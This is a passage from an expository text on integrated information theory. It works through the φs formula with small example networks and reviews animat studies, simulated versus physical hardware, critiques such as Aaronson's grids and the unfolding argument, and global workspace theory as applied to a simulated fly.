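Next, the researcher cuts connections. To cut the connection from A to B means to send B a random 0 or 1 instead of A's value. Cuts have a direction, so the connection from B to A can stay intact. The formula for φs measures how much a cut weakens the link between the present state and its cause and effect:

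φe(θ) = p(e | s) × log₂[ p(e | s) / pθ(e | s) ]

φc(θ) = p(c | s) × log₂[ p(s | c) / pθ(s | c) ]

φs = the smaller of φe(θ′) and φc(θ′)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the system's present state, e is the effect it specifies and c is the cause.
- θ is a cut, meaning a division of the system into parts together with the direction in which we sever each part from the rest.
- p(e | s) is the probability that e follows s, and pθ(e | s) is the same probability after the cut.
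- p(s | c) is the probability that s follows c, and pθ(s | c) is the same probability after the cut.
- p(c | s) is the probability that c came before s, if we assume that all earlier states were equally likely to begin with.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so halving a probability costs 1. If a cut makes the state more likely, the formula counts the loss as 0.
- θ′ is the minimum partition, which is the cut that does the least damage for its size.

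If we cut the connection from A to B, A still turns off because B is off, but B turns on only half the time. The probability of the effect falls from 1 to 1/2, so φe = 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1. The cause side also gives 1. If we cut both connections, the probability falls to 1/4 and each side gives 2.

To compare cuts of different sizes, the theory divides each loss by the largest loss that cut could cause in any system, which equals the number of possible connections it severs. Without this step, the search would tend to choose cuts that separate single units and could miss a weak link between two large groups. Here a single cut gives 1/1 and the double cut gives 2/2, so they tie. The theory breaks ties by taking the cut with the larger undivided loss, so φs is 2 ibits. An ibit, or intrinsic bit, is a bit of information weighted by a probability.

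The pair would also score 2 if both units were off, and they would then stay off forever. The score depends on what would happen in states the system is not in, so a silent unit can contribute as much as an active one. On this theory, it is not a defect in itself that most neurons in Shiu and colleagues' fly brain are silent, as long as they could have fired and made a difference.

### A chain with no way back

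Now suppose that B still copies A, but A turns on and off at random whatever B does. The present state still has some effect on the next one, because if A is on, B will be on next. Cutting the connection from A to B would remove this effect, but cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing, because B has no influence on A. The most likely next states have a probability of 1/2 both before and after this second cut. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and log₂(1) is 0, so φs is 0.

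Albantakis and colleagues justify cutting a connection that isn't there on the grounds that something belongs to a system, from the system's own perspective, only if it can both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it. A one-way chain therefore scores zero, however long it is and however useful its output. Kanai and Ma's row of components would also score zero because it passes every signal forwards, even though it gives the same outputs as their two switches.

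The example is simpler than a real analysis in a few ways. Nothing exists outside the pair, whereas a researcher studying part of a brain has to treat the other neurons as background conditions. The units copy perfectly. We also assumed that A and B are the right units and that one step is the right length of time. A full analysis would consider atoms, molecules, neurons and groups of neurons, over milliseconds or minutes, and choose the scale at which the system is most irreducible.

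### Choosing the complex

The procedure so far scores one set of units. But any network contains many overlapping sets, and under the exclusion postulate only one of them can have experience. This is the set with the highest φs, which is called a complex. The researcher then sets its units aside and looks for the next complex among the rest.

Albantakis and colleagues analyze a network of three units called a, B and C. All three together score 0.13, a and B score 0.17, and a alone scores 0.04. The complex is therefore the pair a and B, which excludes C even though C exchanges signals with both.

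The same could happen in a brain. If some group of neurons in a fly's visual system had a higher φs than any set that overlapped it, that group would have experience by itself, and the whole fly brain would not. According to the theory, a claim that "the fly" has experience is a claim about a particular set of its neurons, which we would have to identify.

### A revision that rewards some unpredictability

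The latest version of the theory gives the copying pair a different result. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* that a system can only make a difference to itself if it has alternatives. An experimenter can set a perfectly reliable unit to 0 and then to 1 and compare the results, but a unit left alone in state 1 can only stay at 1.

They therefore add a requirement they call intrinsic differentiation. For the effect, it equals −log₂ p(e | s), which is 0 if the effect is certain and grows as the effect becomes less likely. The revised φs cannot exceed this value or the corresponding value for the cause. For the perfect copying pair, p(e | s) is 1, so φs falls from 2 to 0.

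If the units sometimes make mistakes, the pair scores above zero again. Suppose that each unit copies correctly 90% of the time. Both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and −log₂ 0.81 is about 0.30. The next table applies both versions of the formula to pairs with different reliability:

| How often each unit copies correctly | φs, 2023 version | φs, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 |
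| 90% | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The pair scores highest in the 2023 version when it is perfectly reliable, but in the 2026 version it must be somewhat unreliable, while its present state still helps predict the next one.

This is a large change to a measure of whether something has experience. It also affects simulated organisms, because programmers usually prefer predictable units. The equations for one neuron in Shiu and colleagues' model are deterministic, so a physical device that followed them exactly would score zero if we took the model neurons as its units. Mayner and colleagues point out that alternatives can also come from the choice of scale. A large unit made of many small parts can be in the same overall state in many different ways, so it may behave unpredictably even if its parts hardly ever do. A score of zero at one scale therefore doesn't rule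 out a higher score at another.

### Animats that run mazes

The first of the two animat studies examined whether integration increases as simulated creatures get better at a task. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved animats that had to get through a long series of walls, each with one door. In every doorway, a signal indicated whether the next door was to the right. The signal vanished as soon as the animat left the doorway, so the animat had to remember it to use it.

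Each animat had twelve on/off units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units that could serve as memory. The researchers started with 300 random networks and evolved them through mutation and selection for 50,000 generations, then repeated this process to give 64 runs in total. The best animat reached 88% of the maximum score. A hand-written controller reached only 93%, because every controller had to be slightly random. The successful animat kept the doorway signal in a single internal unit that fed back to itself.

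Across the 64 final animats, integrated information had a rank correlation of 0.94 with performance, where 1 would mean that the better animat always had the higher score. The correlation was 0.63 for a rival measure, the amount of information the sensors carry about the motors one step later. The link between integrated information and performance probably reflects, in part, a divide between groups, since animats needed at least one unit of memory to score above 70%, and those that used the signal mostly formed a separate group that performed better.

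Even if the theory is correct, this does not show a correlation between skill and experience, because Edlund and colleagues used an early definition of Φ in which cuts had no direction. On that definition, the one-way chain above would score 1 bit instead of 0. The most integrated part of their animats usually contained only sensors and motors, though it occasionally included the memory unit. In later versions of the theory, a sensor that receives no input from the rest of the brain cannot belong to a complex with other units.

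### Animats that catch blocks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, repeated the idea with IIT 3.0, in which one-way influence does not count. Their animats had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden units. Blocks fell while drifting left or right, and the animat had to move under blocks of some sizes and avoid others. It was three squares wide, with a gap between its sensors, so only a block at least three squares wide could activate both at once.

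Evolution began with 100 animats that had no connections in their brains and continued for 60,000 generations. In each generation, every animat faced 128 blocks, and selection favoured those that handled more of them correctly. The researchers ran this 50 times for each of four tasks. In every run, they traced the ancestors of one animat from the final generation back to the beginning and calculated Φ at regular intervals along this line, averaging over the brain states each animat went through during the task.

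The tasks differed mainly in how much the animat had to remember. In Task 1 it had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. It could tell the sizes apart without memory because only the larger blocks activated both sensors, so it needed memory only to work out which way a block was drifting. In Task 2 neither size could activate both sensors, so it also needed memory to judge size. Task 4 was the hardest, because all the blocks were large and the animat had to combine what it had sensed over at least three time steps.

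| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final performance | Perfect final animats (of 50) | Perfect animats with Φ above 0 | Average correlation of Φ with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 | 6 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 | 16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0 | – | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0 | – | 0.50 |

In Task 1, thirteen runs ended with an animat that dealt correctly with all 128 blocks. In six of these animats, the hidden units influenced one another in both directions, and Φ was above zero. In the other seven, Φ was exactly zero. If IIT 3.0 is correct and someone built these brains, six would have some experience and seven would have none, even though all thirteen had the same perfect score in the game.

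The seven animats with a Φ of zero all had the same wiring, with two hidden units that each stored information by feeding back to itself but did not form a loop with each other. IIT 3.0 did not allow a single unit to be a complex, because it cannot be cut in two. IIT 4.0 does, so each of these seven brains might contain one or two single-unit complexes. The 2026 revision would take away the scores of all thirteen, at least at the scale of the hidden units, because the animats followed fully deterministic rules. Depending on the version of the theory, six of the thirteen could count as having experience, or perhaps all of them, or none.

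In one run, an animat's ancestors became integrated around generation 9,000 as their performance improved. Around generation 14,000, a change reduced Φ to zero again and performance jumped. Later descendants played perfectly without any integration. If Φ measures experience, this lineage evolved a capacity for experience and then lost it while getting better at the game.

### Equal scores in the game are not identical behaviour

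The thirteen animats performed equally well but did not all behave the same way. Albantakis and colleagues collected every animat that played Task 1 perfectly at any point in any run. Those with integrated brains showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, and those without showed 44. Two animats could both catch a block after taking different paths to it. The experiment therefore shows that systems that perform equally well can have opposite scores, which is a weaker result than showing that functionally equivalent systems can have opposite scores.

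The stronger claim is also true mathematically. Albantakis and colleagues note that, with enough units and time, a brain with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any task. A designer can replace a loop with a long series of one-way copies, as in Kanai and Ma's row of components. The animats' evolution supported only the weaker claim because they had at most four hidden units.

The variety might itself be an advantage. When many different integrated networks can solve a task, evolution is more likely to find one, and a mutation is less likely to ruin it. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that a population of such animats would also adapt faster to a change in the environment, although they did not test this.

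### Memory favours integration when units are scarce

Performance was a better guide to integration in the other tasks. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect animats were integrated. In Task 4, no animat was perfect, but all eight that got more than 90% right were integrated, and the best animat without integration got 89.8%. The most successful animat in Task 4 had an average Φ of 1.13, compared with 0.10 for a typical integrated brain that had solved Task 1.

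This is probably because a network with loops needs fewer units to do the same task. In a one-way chain, a signal passes from unit to unit and then leaves, so four units can hold it for only a few steps. Units that influence one another can keep information circulating, and combinations of them can do jobs that no single unit does. An animat that needs a long memory and has only four hidden units will probably do better with loops.

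Albantakis and colleagues tested this explanation by making Task 1 harder without changing the blocks. When they disabled one sensor, the animats could no longer recognise a large block from a single reading, and they evolved more integrated brains. Three of the four best animats had a complex. Disabling one motor also led to higher Φ. Random sensor errors made no difference on average. The 20 animats that coped best with the errors tended to have larger complexes, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

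Even so, performance predicted Φ poorly during most of this evolution. The average correlation was only 0.50 in Task 4 and close to zero in Task 1. These figures are not comparable with the 0.94 from the maze study, because Edlund and colleagues used an older version of Φ and compared the final animats of different runs, whereas the correlations here are between Φ and performance over the generations within each run.

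A living fly has to remember where it has been and which smells are dangerous, using a brain small enough to carry in flight. If the theory is correct, these pressures make it more likely that evolution gave flies integrated brains. Albantakis and colleagues propose this as a reason consciousness evolved. But the argument depends on neurons being scarce, and an engineer who trains a controller for a virtual fly can add as many artificial neurons as the computer will hold. There is therefore much less reason to expect feedback loops in the trained network. The same flight through the same virtual room would be some evidence of integration in an evolved fly with a tiny brain, but hardly any in a trained one with a large network.

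### Scores for brains that nobody built

All these numbers describe the animats as if they were physical devices. To calculate Φ, the researchers took the transition table of each animat's network and treated each unit as a physical component that could affect the others. An engineer could build such a device from eight switches and some wire, and the score would apply to it.

While the animats were evolving, their units were only numbers in a computer's memory, and the program looked up what each unit should do next. Therefore, according to integrated information theory, whether anything had experience during the experiment depends on the computer's score, which may be completely different from the animats' score.

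The scores could still help someone decide which animats to build or avoid building, depending on whether they wanted to create a system with experience. Researchers can also use the scores to track how integration changes over thousands of generations, which nobody can do with living animals. For a simulated fly, the corresponding question is whether a physical copy of its network would have a high φs.

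### Why nobody can score a fly

Nobody can answer that question for a fly, because the calculation grows too quickly with the number of units. To find the minimum partition by brute force, a computer has to try every way of dividing the network into parts. There are 877 ways to divide seven units, 115,975 for ten and about 682 billion for 18. Edlund and colleagues could handle 18 units with a fast algorithm, though none of the animats they analysed had more than 12.

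For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, the number of possible divisions has 458 digits. If a computer had checked a trillion divisions every second since the Big Bang, its total would have only 30 digits. IIT 4.0 makes the search longer because each division allows several cuts in different directions. The copying pair, for example, can be divided in only one way, but that division allows three cuts.

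The computer would also have to repeat the search for every set of neurons that might be the complex. For Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model, the number of possible sets has more than 38,000 digits. The computer would then have to repeat all of this for groups of neurons, parts of neurons and different lengths of time. Faster computers will not solve this, so researchers would need either a mathematical shortcut or a substitute for Φ that is easier to calculate.

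Edlund and colleagues tested one substitute, Φ_atom, which avoids the search by considering only the division of the network into single units:

Φ_atom = (sum over all units of H[unit now | same unit next]) − H[whole network now | whole network next]

Here H is uncertainty in bits, and H[unit now | same unit next] is the uncertainty that remains about a unit's present value once we know its next value. The formula therefore measures how much better we can infer the network's present state from its next state as a whole than from each unit's next value separately.

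We can test the substitute, Φ_atom, on the one-way chain, in which A is random and B copies A. A's next value gives no information about its present value, and the same is true of B, so each present value has 1 bit of uncertainty and the sum is 2 bits. If we know both next values, we can infer A's present value from B's next value, so only B's present value remains unknown, which is 1 bit. Φ_atom is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The chain's φs is 0, so Φ_atom gives a positive score to a system that has no experience according to IIT 4.0.

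In the maze study, the correlation between Φ_atom and performance was 0.78, compared with 0.94 for the version of Φ that it replaced. Edlund and colleagues warn that Φ_atom can be higher or lower than the real value, and that it partly measures how much information a network processes, whether or not the network integrates that information. A high Φ_atom for a fly brain would show that its neurons carry information about one another over time, which is already accepted.

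Even Φ_atom would be hard to calculate for a whole fly. Modellers would have to estimate the uncertainty of the network from a simulation that visits only a tiny fraction of its possible states. They could calculate Φ_atom, or φs, for a dozen neurons in the feeding circuit. But they would still not know whether those neurons form a complex, because a larger set containing them might score higher, just as the pair a and B scored higher than a alone.

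In IIT 4.0, φs is zero for any set of several units unless each unit can influence every other, directly or through the rest of the set. A neuron that lies on no loop in the wiring diagram therefore cannot belong to a complex with other neurons, and a computer can find such neurons quickly, even in a connectome. For example, if MN9, the proboscis neuron, sends nothing back to the brain in the model, it cannot share a complex with the neurons that drive it. The search does not determine whether the many thousands of remaining neurons would form one large complex, many tiny ones or, if the 2026 revision is right and the neurons are too predictable, none.

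## Why integrated information theory looks at the computer and not the program

Anyone with the program for Eon's simulated fly can read off how its neurons are connected. If there were only a dozen neurons, they could also calculate a value of Φ. Giulio Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch deny that the computer, or anything else in the room, would have that value. In *Consciousness* (2014), they argue that the Φ of a simulated brain is as virtual as the gravity of a simulated star. A computer can calculate how a giant star bends space-time, but the calculation does not bend space-time around the computer.

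Like the argument about simulated storms, this one is weak because simulating some things, such as addition, produces the real thing. Tononi and Koch class experience with gravity rather than with addition because, in their theory, experience is a physical system's causal power over itself, and a model neuron has no causal power beyond that of the transistors that store and update its numbers. But this reason comes from the theory, so the star example doesn't independently support the theory.

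The computer itself is as real as a brain, so the theory applies to it. Tononi and Koch suspected that it would break down into many tiny complexes existing on the very short time scale of the computer's clock, partly because a logic gate exchanges signals with only a few other gates, whereas a neuron can have thousands of connections.

### A computer with 117 units

Ten years later, they and their colleagues checked this suspicion on a computer small enough to analyse. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues compared pairs of systems in which one is a simple computer that simulates the other.

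The system to be simulated has four on/off units, called P, Q, R and S. Together they form a single complex, with a high Φ for such a small system. As Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain, the computer has 117 on/off units and the same basic design as an ordinary computer. Four of its registers (small stores of data), called P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulation. Other registers hold the program, which is the transition table of the four-unit system. This table has 16 rows, one for each possible state. The computer simulates one step as follows:

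1. The four data registers hold the present state, for example 1, 0, 1, 1.
2. A multiplexer, which is a switch that selects one signal from many, uses this state to find the next state in the stored table.
3. Buffer units hold the next state until the clock lets it through.
4. The data registers take on the new state, and the cycle starts again.

The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of the original system. Apart from this delay, its four registers go through the same states as P, Q, R and S for as long as both systems run.

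Findlay and colleagues then scored the computer as a physical object and found that its φs as a whole is zero. A set of units scores zero if influence between any two of its parts flows only one way. A computer's clock normally drives the other parts without being affected by them, and a stored program determines the next state without being changed by it. The computer contains 24 small complexes rather than one large one, and none has a Φ above 6. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, locate such complexes in parts like the clock and the memory registers, and describe the whole computer as an aggregate of "dust".

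The researchers then had the computer simulate a different system, made up of W, X, Y and Z. It followed Rule 110, which sets each cell in a row according to its own last value and those of its two neighbours. The new system's causal structure was very different from that of P, Q, R and S, but the computer's own small complexes stayed much the same when it ran the new program. If the theory is correct, the computer may have 24 faint experiences, but none of them is related to the system it is simulating.

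Marshall and colleagues report that analysing the computer's gates in groups, rather than one by one, does not recover the causal structure of P, Q, R and S. The theory allows large units, but each has to be integrated itself, and two units cannot share a part. We could try to form four large units, one for each simulated unit, but all four registers rely on the same multiplexer and stored table, so the gates do not divide neatly into four. Marshall and colleagues attribute their result partly to bottlenecks, where many influences have to pass through a few shared components.

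The result is convincing for this computer, but how far it extends is less clear. Marshall and colleagues argue that the design could be enlarged to simulate any system without becoming more integrated. Nobody has done the calculation for a real processor, which has billions of transistors and many internal feedback loops. One-way connections would still give the processor as a whole a score of zero, but it might contain larger complexes than the toy computer does.

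Under the 2026 revision of the theory, a fully predictable system scores zero. The units in P, Q, R and S are predictable too, so the original would score zero, at least at the scale of its units, and the contrast with the computer would disappear. Marshall and colleagues propose studying pairs of systems with some randomness built in, which would show whether the contrast survives.

### Three timers with the same output

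The same point can be made with two units. Suppose a simulated fly sweeps its front legs over its antennae on every fourth tick, and an engineer wants to build a physical timer for the movement. The timer has two on/off units, A and B, and the legs sweep whenever both are off. The engineer could build it in three ways:

- **A loop.** A takes the value that B just had, and B takes the opposite of the value that A just had.
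- **A counter.** B flips at every tick, and A flips only if B was on.
- **A row.** This is Kanai and Ma's row of components, with a new A and a new B for every tick, following the same rules as the loop.

These are the scores under the 2023 formula:

| Timer | States of A and B, in order | φs of the whole timer | Complexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 00, 01, 11, 10, then 00 again | 2 | One, containing A and B |
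| Counter | 00, 01, 10, 11, then 00 again | 0 | Two, A alone and B alone, each with a φs of 1 |
| Row | 00, 01, 11, 10, then 00 again | 0 | None |

The loop scores 2 for the same reason as the pair of units that copy each other does. The counter as a whole scores zero because A never affects B, but each unit affects its own next value, which in IIT 4.0 is enough to make it a complex by itself.

The legs sweep on the same ticks in all three cases, so nobody watching the fly could tell them apart. But if the 2023 version of the theory is correct, replacing the counter with the loop would merge two minimal subjects of experience into one.

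### The fly model on three kinds of hardware

Suppose engineers run the same connectome model on three machines, each connected to the same virtual body. The fly walks up to the banana and eats it the same way each time.

The first machine has an ordinary processor, like the one that runs Eon's fly. It uses the same circuits for each model neuron in turn and for the leg joints. According to integrated information theory, this simulated fly has no experience. The chip may contain many tiny complexes, but they would also be there if it were running a spreadsheet. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that the computer would probably break down into parts regardless of its software, so a more faithful fly model would make no difference.

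The second machine is neuromorphic, meaning that its chips are organised somewhat like a nervous system. They keep data close to the circuits that use it and communicate mainly when a neuron spikes. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a whole fly connectome, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips at Sandia National Laboratories. The simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, and the speed advantage grew when fewer neurons were active.

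Running on Loihi 2 does not necessarily bring the simulated fly any closer to having experience. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) notes that Loihi 2 is a digital chip. Each of its cores uses the same circuits to update many model neurons in turn, and spikes travel as addressed messages through a shared network. The proboscis neuron MN9 is therefore still a set of numbers in memory, with no component of its own. But many cores work at once and affect one another, so the chips might contain larger complexes than an ordinary processor does, though these need not correspond to anything in a fly.

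Nobody has calculated φs for Loihi 2. Tononi and colleagues exclude fully neuromorphic computers from their argument that simulations have no experience of their own. Marshall and colleagues plan to analyse a model of such a computer while it simulates another system. They think the computer might have very little causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the simulated system, or a rich structure that matches it. They warn that the calculation will be harder than for an ordinary computer, because neuromorphic machines lack the bottlenecks that allow shortcuts.

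*FPGAFly* (2026) puts the 166,700-neuron connectome of the male fly on one field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose users decide how its logic cells are connected. Even this chip cannot give each of the model's connections its own circuit, because the male fly has 124 million synaptic connections, far more than the number of logic cells in the largest FPGAs.

The third machine, which does not exist yet, would have one physical component for every neuron and a separate wire for every connection. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met all the theory's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. By the same reasoning, a machine with the causal structure of a living fly's brain would have whatever experience the fly has, if any. It would not need the virtual body,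 since the theory does not require a system to do anything to be conscious.

A machine wired according to Shiu and colleagues' model would lack the fly's electrical synapses and neuromodulators, so its causal structure would differ from the living fly's. Under the 2026 revision, the machine would need some noise in its components to have a positive score at the scale of neurons, and real components are slightly noisy. Nobody knows how high that score would be, or whether the whole network would form one complex.

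### More than one value of Φ

We can judge hardware by its score only if it has a single score. Hanson and Walker (2020) object in *On the Non-uniqueness Problem in Integrated Information Theory* that the theory does not always determine one, because its procedure repeatedly looks for a maximum or a minimum and several candidates can tie.

The pair of units that copy each other, for example, has a φs of 2 rather than 1 only because the 2023 version includes a rule for breaking ties between cuts. Hanson and Walker were criticising an earlier version, and better rules can deal with many of their cases. A critic can still ask why experience should depend on this tie-breaking rule rather than another.

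The objection matters more for machines than for animals. Exact ties are probably rare in a living fly because no two of its neurons are exactly alike, but digital chips contain huge numbers of identical parts.

### Aaronson's grids

A measure of experience should also give high scores to the right things. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated that a circuit that only does simple decoding could have a higher Φ than a human brain if it were large enough.

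Even a flat grid of identical logic gates is a problem for integrated information theory. Suppose a million gates form a square with 1,000 on each side, and each gate exchanges signals with its neighbours. Cutting the square in half severs 1,000 links in each direction, and cutting a square of four million gates severs 2,000. The grid becomes harder to divide as it grows, although it does nothing useful at any size. Aaronson used an early version of Φ, so his exact values do not carry over to IIT 4.0, but the theory's defenders do not deny that some simple grids score highly.

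Tononi agreed that a large enough grid would be conscious, and asked Aaronson to consider what it is like to stare at a blank wall. A person doing this hardly thinks or acts, but still experiences a wide expanse in which every place has a position relative to the others. Tononi thinks that grid-like areas at the back of the human cortex are responsible for this experience. A fly's visual system also repeats similar circuits for each of the eye's roughly 800 facets, so if he is right, the visual system might be a good place to look for experience in a fly.

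In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson replied that if someone invented a thermometer that gave ice a higher reading than boiling water, we would conclude that the thermometer was wrong, because boiling water is one of the examples that give "hot" its meaning. He thinks we should likewise reject a measure of consciousness that ranks a grid above a person.

The analogy is imperfect because we can feel that boiling water is hot but cannot independently check that a grid feels nothing. Aaronson's objection still works without certainty that grids feel nothing. The theory implies that some grids have experience, so it cannot be more probable than that conclusion. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that some grids have experience should give the theory a probability of at most 5%.

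The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* that, on integrated information theory, people could easily design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. The theory implies that printing a large grid would be a better way to make a machine with a great deal of experience than copying a fly.

### The unfolding argument

If the theory gives the wrong answer about grids, or about computers, we would like an experiment to reveal it. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that no experiment could. Their unfolding argument runs roughly as follows:

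1. Scientists can test a theory of consciousness only against what people say and do.
2. For any network with feedback loops, someone could design a network without loops that gives the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, up to some chosen length.
3. Two such networks would give the same reports in every experiment.
4. According to integrated information theory, the first network may have experience and the second has none.
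5. So if the reports are reliable in both cases, the theory is false. If they are not, no report can tell us whether the theory is right.

The loop and the row from the timer example are a pair of this kind. A brain could in principle be unfolded in the same way, although the result would be enormous.

Defenders of the theory mostly object to how the argument treats reports. They argue that each of us knows we have experience, and other people are built like us, so we have good reason to trust what they say about theirs. A network without loops is not built like us, and it could report experience without having any. Marshall and colleagues therefore want to test the theory in healthy adults before extrapolating to other systems.

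This answer is reasonable when applied to people, but it does not help much with machines. A rival theory could match integrated information theory on every human brain but also imply that unfolded networks and ordinary computers have experiences. No experiment on people could favour one theory over the other, so we would have to choose on other grounds, such as which gives the better explanation.

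The theory predicts that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, and this prediction has a similar problem. If an experimenter disabled neurons that would have stayed silent anyway, the person's experience could change, according to the theory. But no other neuron would receive a different signal, so the person would say exactly what they would have said otherwise.

Hanson and Walker also gave the unfolding argument a more formal version, using digital circuits that go through equivalent states with and without feedback. The loop and the counter illustrate the argument. If we describe both timers only as cycles of four states, they are the same machine, and the theory contradicts itself by giving that machine two scores. If we also specify how A and B encode the four states, the timers are different machines and the contradiction disappears, but then no behaviour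 could count against the scores. Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory should give the same verdict on systems that we cannot distinguish using our evidence.

That standard is demanding, and other theories may not meet it either. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) argues that theories based on function, as well as those based on causal structure, fail reasonable tests of whether a theory is falsifiable and non-trivial. Someone who rejects integrated information theory because of the unfolding argument should therefore check whether the argument also applies to the theory they prefer. Someone who thinks experience requires a global workspace, for example, would have to explain how their theory applies to a lookup table that behaves as if it had one.

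### Moving a brain onto one computer

The replacement argument, in which an engineer swaps a person's neurons for silicon parts, also challenges the theory. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan uses variations on this argument to question the claim that even a flawless digital simulation of a brain would lack consciousness.

The engineer first replaces each neuron with its own chip and connects the chips as the neurons were connected. According to integrated information theory, the person's experience can continue if the chips affect one another as the neurons did. The engineer then replaces the chips, one at a time, with radio links to a single computer, which takes over their calculations. When the last chip has been replaced, every muscle still receives the same signals and the person still describes a bright red sunset,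 but according to the theory, nobody is experiencing it.

The change might also be sudden. As the engineer removes chips, the φs of the large set falls, and eventually a smaller set within it could have a higher φs and become the complex instead. One radio link could then end the person's experience as they knew it. Such an abrupt loss follows from the exclusion postulate, though David Chalmers treated it as too implausible to accept.

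A defender of the theory can accept this. Tononi and colleagues hold that only what exists for itself can truly cause anything, so the computer's words about the sunset would come from "dust" and not from a subject, while a living person's words would still come from that person's experience. This position is consistent but awkward, because it means that a computer without any experience could produce, word for word, a person's most sincere and detailed description of an experience.

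### Kanai and Ma on the small computer

Kanai and Ma call Findlay and colleagues' result a sharp modern version of the objection to simulated consciousness. Both groups agree that two systems need more than the same outputs to have the same experience, but they disagree about what else has to match. Kanai and Ma look at how a system's internal states respond to interference, which lets us compare P, Q, R and S with the computer more closely.

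If someone forces P to stay on, the other units go through the states that the transition table gives for an active P. If someone forces the register P′ to stay on, the multiplexer looks up the same rows, and Q′, R′ and S′ go through the same states, one step every eight updates. The registers therefore respond as the original units do, unlike a recording or a simple list of outputs.

P affects Q directly, whereas P′ affects Q′ only through the multiplexer and the stored table. Changing a single bit of that table would alter how the registers behave from then on, and nothing in P, Q, R and S corresponds to such a bit. According to integrated information theory, this difference is decisive. A functionalist can regard the table and the multiplexer as the means by which P′ affects Q′, much as one neuron signals another through chemicals that are distinct from both.

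Kanai and Ma leave open whether the computer has the relevant organisation. Some theories may count integrated causal power as part of that organisation, and if such a theory is right, the computer lacks something that matters. But they argue that Findlay and colleagues' calculation cannot establish this by itself. It shows that the computer lacks the structure that experience requires if integrated information theory is true, and the theory still needs independent support.

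### The charge of pseudoscience

In 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that journalists were presenting it as a leading, well-tested theory although nobody had tested its central claims, and they worried about its implications for simple circuits, lab-grown brain tissue and the like. Tononi and his colleagues replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that the dispute was a clash between two paradigms, one that starts from experience and one that starts from what a system does. Marshall and colleagues similarly describe functionalism as a dominant but "largely unexamined" assumption.

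The label is too harsh for the parts of the theory that concern brains. Tononi and Koch (2015) ask why the cerebral cortex gives rise to consciousness and the cerebellum does not, although the cerebellum has more neurons. The theory's answer is that the cerebellum should not be very integrated, because it consists largely of separate modules through which signals pass in one direction. The theory also inspired a useful clinical measure, the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of the electrical response. The response is typically simple in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, and more complex in people who are awake or dreaming.

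This success supports the general idea that consciousness goes with activity that is both varied and connected. It supports the exact formula much less, because the index does not measure φs and other theories can also explain the results. In a large study published in 2025, researchers tested predictions of integrated information theory and global workspace theory in the same volunteers, and the results challenged both. All this evidence comes from human brains, in which integration and function change together. A fly model on an ordinary processor reproduces the function of a fly's brain without its integration, so the theory's conclusion about the model depends on the part that these experiments do not test.

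## What global workspace theory requires of a simulated organism

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, borrowing from AI programs whose specialised routines shared results on a common "blackboard". The theory holds that experience depends on which information reaches which parts of a system. On the most common reading, the choice of chip therefore does not matter, whereas in integrated information theory it does. A simulated fly would need a particular organisation to qualify as conscious under global workspace theory, and nobody has shown that any fly model has it.

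### From the senses to the workspace and back

Imagine a simulated fly with separate processes for taste, touch, vision, memory and movement. It has sugar under its leg and dust on its antenna, and a shadow is growing overhead. If the fly has a global workspace, the following happens:

1. The processes work in parallel, each on its own signals. None of this work involves experience.
2. Their results compete to enter the workspace. A strong signal has an advantage (bottom-up attention), and so does a signal that bears on what the workspace already contains (top-down attention).
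3. The winner, say the shadow, enters a store that can hold very little at once, and stays there for a while.
4. The store broadcasts "shadow overhead" to the other processes, including those whose own signals lost.
5. The receivers use it in different ways. Memory looks up what followed earlier shadows, and movement prepares for a jump. Their results can then compete for entry too.

The fly would experience the shadow, but not the sugar or the dust, as long as the shadow stayed in the store. Some supporters of the theory claim only that content in the store is available for reasoning and action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, take it to be a theory of experience as well. The theory bears on whether a simulated fly feels anything only if it is read this way.

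A creature could also manage without a workspace by connecting its processes directly. Ten processes would need 90 one-way connections for each to reach every other, but only 20 if they all communicated through a shared store. However, the store is a bottleneck that keeps most signals out.

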